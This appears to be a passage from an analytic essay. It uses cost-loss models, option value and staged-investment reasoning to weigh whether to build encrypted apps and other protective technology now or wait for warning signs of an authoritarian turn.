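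B and p have to cover the same cases. The probabilities in the table include short-lived turns, so B should be the average loss over mild and severe cases. A calculation for lasting dictatorships alone should use a larger B and roughly half the historical rate.

### Choosing an alarm

Waiting is a policy only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as an alarm. One of the five levels of the *Authoritarian Threat Index*, from the American advocacy group Protect Democracy, could serve as that alarm. At level 2, violations are unusual for a settled democracy but don't yet threaten breakdown. At level 3, they signal a high potential for future breakdown, and at level 4 they threaten democracy's survival in the near term. A planner who builds at level 2 will pay for many false alarms, and one who waits for level 4 may start too late. An earlier trigger raises both q and s, so it improves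 the waiting policy only if the benefit of a higher q exceeds the cost of the extra false alarms.

The alarm has arguably already sounded for the United States. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes an International IDEA assessment that put American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurements. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) is less dramatic, with one area stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern between July and October. If the alarm has sounded, s is 1 and the threshold for building now rather than waiting falls to zero. Someone who had planned to wait for this alarm should then be building, provided p is still above c / (eB). Anyone who instead raises the trigger to a higher level now may raise it again when that level is reached.

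People may also ignore the alarm. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add to the weather model the probability r that people act on a warning. A policy of waiting then builds with probability sr and succeeds in time with probability qr, so the threshold becomes (1 − sr)c / ((1 − qr)eB). With q at 0.9 and r at one half, the threshold for building now falls from 7% to about 1.5%. Warnings about democracy are easy to ignore because they divide people by party and many earlier ones were false.

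Building late may also cost more or less than building now. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr model a coastal site that decides every six hours whether to prepare for a hurricane or wait for the next forecast, with preparation getting more expensive as the storm approaches. If a protective tool costs twice as much after an alarm, the 7% threshold falls to 4%. But AI may make software cheaper to write later. At a tenth of today's cost, the threshold would rise to 9.7%, though persuading people to use the tool would not get cheaper.

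### When keeping the option open is worth paying for

Option value is the value of being able to postpone a decision that can't be undone. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 now, so building at once gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $386 on average, or $86 more, because the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth $550 if the price fell. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a bad price.

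McDonald and Siegel (1982) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. Applying that rule to protective technology would double the break-even probability, from 1% to 2% in the example.

Waiting has option value only if it brings news that could change the decision. The November 2028 election will bring such news, since Bright Line Watch's experts expect very different futures depending on who wins. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian turn before then, which would leave no time to build, and a 60% chance of a result reassuring enough to make the tool unnecessary. Waiting then saves 60% of $100 million, or $60 million on average. With e at 1%, waiting costs 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion, so the tool is worth building now. With e at 0.05%, waiting costs $50 million, so it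 is slightly better than building now.

McDonald and Siegel open their paper with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. Digging it would damage the park permanently, but a decision not to dig can be reversed later. A national register of citizens' religion is similar, because a government can start one whenever it needs to but can't be sure of deleting every copy. Option value therefore favours not collecting the data. But the money and work spent on an encrypted app can't be recovered, so option value favours waiting to build one, at least if it wouldn't take long.

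The argument for waiting is weaker if the opportunity can disappear. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, and find that the more likely this is, the less there is to gain by waiting. A ban on new encrypted apps would likewise end the opportunity to build one. Such a ban is most likely under the kind of government that would make the app valuable, so waiting is riskier than in their model.

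A rival can have a similar effect. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that the fear of a competitor moving first can shrink or remove the value of waiting, and can speed up investment when a product is worth more as others adopt it. Messaging apps gain value this way, since people join the one their friends use. The competitor can be a government, as when Russia decided to have its state-backed app Max preinstalled on new phones.

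Long construction times also favour an early start, because good or bad news may come too late to act on. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment in quick projects, but that a moderate amount can encourage investment in slow ones. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports that when construction takes a long time, a firm may invest slightly earlier but in a smaller plant.

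That suggests a fourth policy of doing the slow, cheap part now. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* studies projects where a firm spends money in stages and can change its plans as it learns more. For a protective tool, the early stage might be the design, the security review and a small group of users. Suppose this costs $20 million and raises q from 0.25 to 0.7, and the other $80 million is due only if the alarm sounds. The policy then costs $44 million on average and beats the other three when p is between about 0.6% and 1.9%. Above that, building everything now is better. Individuals can also prepare in stages. A commenter on the forum post quoted a newsletter's advice to consider getting a residency permit abroad, which makes leaving quicker without requiring anyone to leave.

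### What the formula leaves out

Protective tools are useful even in a country that never turns authoritarian. Encryption stops thieves and foreign spies as well as a hostile government at home, and Buterin argues in *d/acc* that technology for surviving a threat is often closely related to technology that improves ordinary life. If these benefits are worth b over the period, the formula should use c − b in place of c. Ordinary benefits of $3 million a year add up to $75 million over 25 years, which lowers the break-even probability from 1% to 0.25%. If the ordinary benefits exceed the cost, the tool is worth building whatever p is.

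Harm from misuse raises the break-even probability in the same way. Harm of $20 million a year would add $500 million to the cost and raise the break-even probability to 6%. Going by Jardine and colleagues' figures on Tor, the harm and the benefit may also fall on different countries.

A tool that nobody maintains becomes obsolete, so c has to include upkeep. Signal estimated in 2023 that running its service would cost about $50 million a year by 2025, which is $1.25 billion over 25 years. If protection against a turn in one country were the service's only purpose, the break-even probability at e = 1% would be 12.5%.

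One tool can serve many countries, so it is worth building if peB, added up across all of them, is larger than c. For 20 countries with the same risk and the same loss, the break-even probability is a twentieth of that for one country. Countries that are already autocracies count with p equal to 1. Collier notes in *The Secret History of Tor* that the US government helps to fund the network and that the BBC and Facebook offer versions of their sites on it for people under authoritarian rule. A tool built mainly for those users could be worth building without any forecast about Denmark or the United States, and Danes and Americans would have it if they needed it. This is probably the best reason to fund censorship-resistant networks now. These networks do nothing about domestic databases, which each country has to limit for itself.

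Campaigning for protective technology could raise p, if telling people that their democracy is likely to fall made them less willing to defend it. With B at $1 trillion, a rise of one hundredth of a percentage point costs $100 million, as much as the tool. There is some evidence that alarming claims change beliefs. Bright Line Watch found that the share of Republicans who think American elections are free of pervasive fraud fell from 50% in February 2025 to 25% in July 2026, while Trump kept making unsupported claims of fraud. It is less clear whether such beliefs bring democracies down. Treisman, who thinks the warnings of decline are alarmist, calls the evidence that weak public support causes breakdown anecdotal at best. Protective technology could also lower p, if a population that is harder to spy on makes an authoritarian turn less attractive to attempt.

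The formula also compares the tool only with doing nothing. The same $100 million could pay for election monitors or lawsuits, which try to prevent a turn. At p = 7% and e = 1%, the tool removes 0.07% of B on average. A programme that lowered the risk from 7% to 6.93% would do as much good, and would also protect people an app can't help. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the comparison doesn't show that prevention is better. But an estimate of e alone can't justify spending the money on software.

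### Objections to pricing freedom

Richardson points out that the weather model needs every consequence to have a numerical value. That is reasonable for a spoiled crop but much harder to accept for a journalist's years in prison. A national total also doesn't show who suffers. Most people in the Netherlands survived the German occupation, but 73% of the country's Jews did not. A tool that averts 1% of the total loss might avert a much larger share of the loss suffered by the people a government singles out, and many would say those people have a claim to protection even if their loss is a small part of the total.

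People who won't put a price on an authoritarian turn still have to decide how much to spend, and they can work backwards from that amount. With p at 7% and e at 0.1%, spending $100 million makes sense only if a turn would be at least as bad as losing $1.4 trillion. A person may be sure that it would be worse than that without having an exact figure in mind. The money can also be translated into lives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the $10 billion that the tool saves in the example is equivalent to preventing about 770 deaths. Readers can judge whether a given app would do that much good under a given kind of government, and many apps plainly would not.

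A stricter version of the objection holds that private communication is a right, which a state must respect however likely or unlikely an authoritarian turn is. This gives a government a good reason not to read letters or record people's religion, and that reason doesn't depend on any calculation. It helps less when a foundation is choosing between an encrypted app and a legal defence fund, since both protect rights and the money is limited.

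### Objections to acting on small, uncertain probabilities

If B is large enough, the formula will approve almost any project, however unlikely it is to work. Someone who counts a permanent global dictatorship as a thousand times the loss in the example could use the formula to justify a tool with one chance in a million of helping. This serious weakness comes from the lack of evidence for e, not from the low chance of a turn. People routinely act on probabilities as low as those in the forecasts for democracy. Richardson lists the cost-loss ratios that researchers have found in real decisions: 2% to 5% for fruit growers, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for treating icy roads. But grit is known to work on ice, and fruit growers have years of records showing that their precautions work, whereas e is a guess. A sensible rule is not to let a huge B make up for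 an e that has no evidence behind it.

Fruit growers and airlines also make the same choice hundreds of times, so their losses average out, whereas a country may face an authoritarian turn once or never. Richardson's model assumes a user who cares only about the average, but people who dread a catastrophe often pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as they do for house insurance. This aversion strengthens the case for protection that reliably removes part of the loss, such as deleting a database. It adds less to the case for a tool with a 1% chance of preventing the whole loss, because the worst outcome remains possible and the money has been spent.

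The choice between building now and never building depends only on the average estimate of p, because the expected saving rises in proportion to p. Someone who thinks 1% and 37% equally likely should decide as if p were 19%. Some critics would act on a known risk but object that nobody knows p and that a range from 1% to 37% is too wide to support a decision. That uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it is likely to shrink while there is still time to build.

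Many people who don't trust the odds are more cautious than that and prepare for the worst plausible case. The economist Laura Delaney notes a standard result that such investors commit sooner than others when a project pays a single lump sum. With protective technology, a cautious person who is unsure about p will assume that a turn is likely and build, but one who is unsure about e will assume that the tool fails and spend the money on something else.
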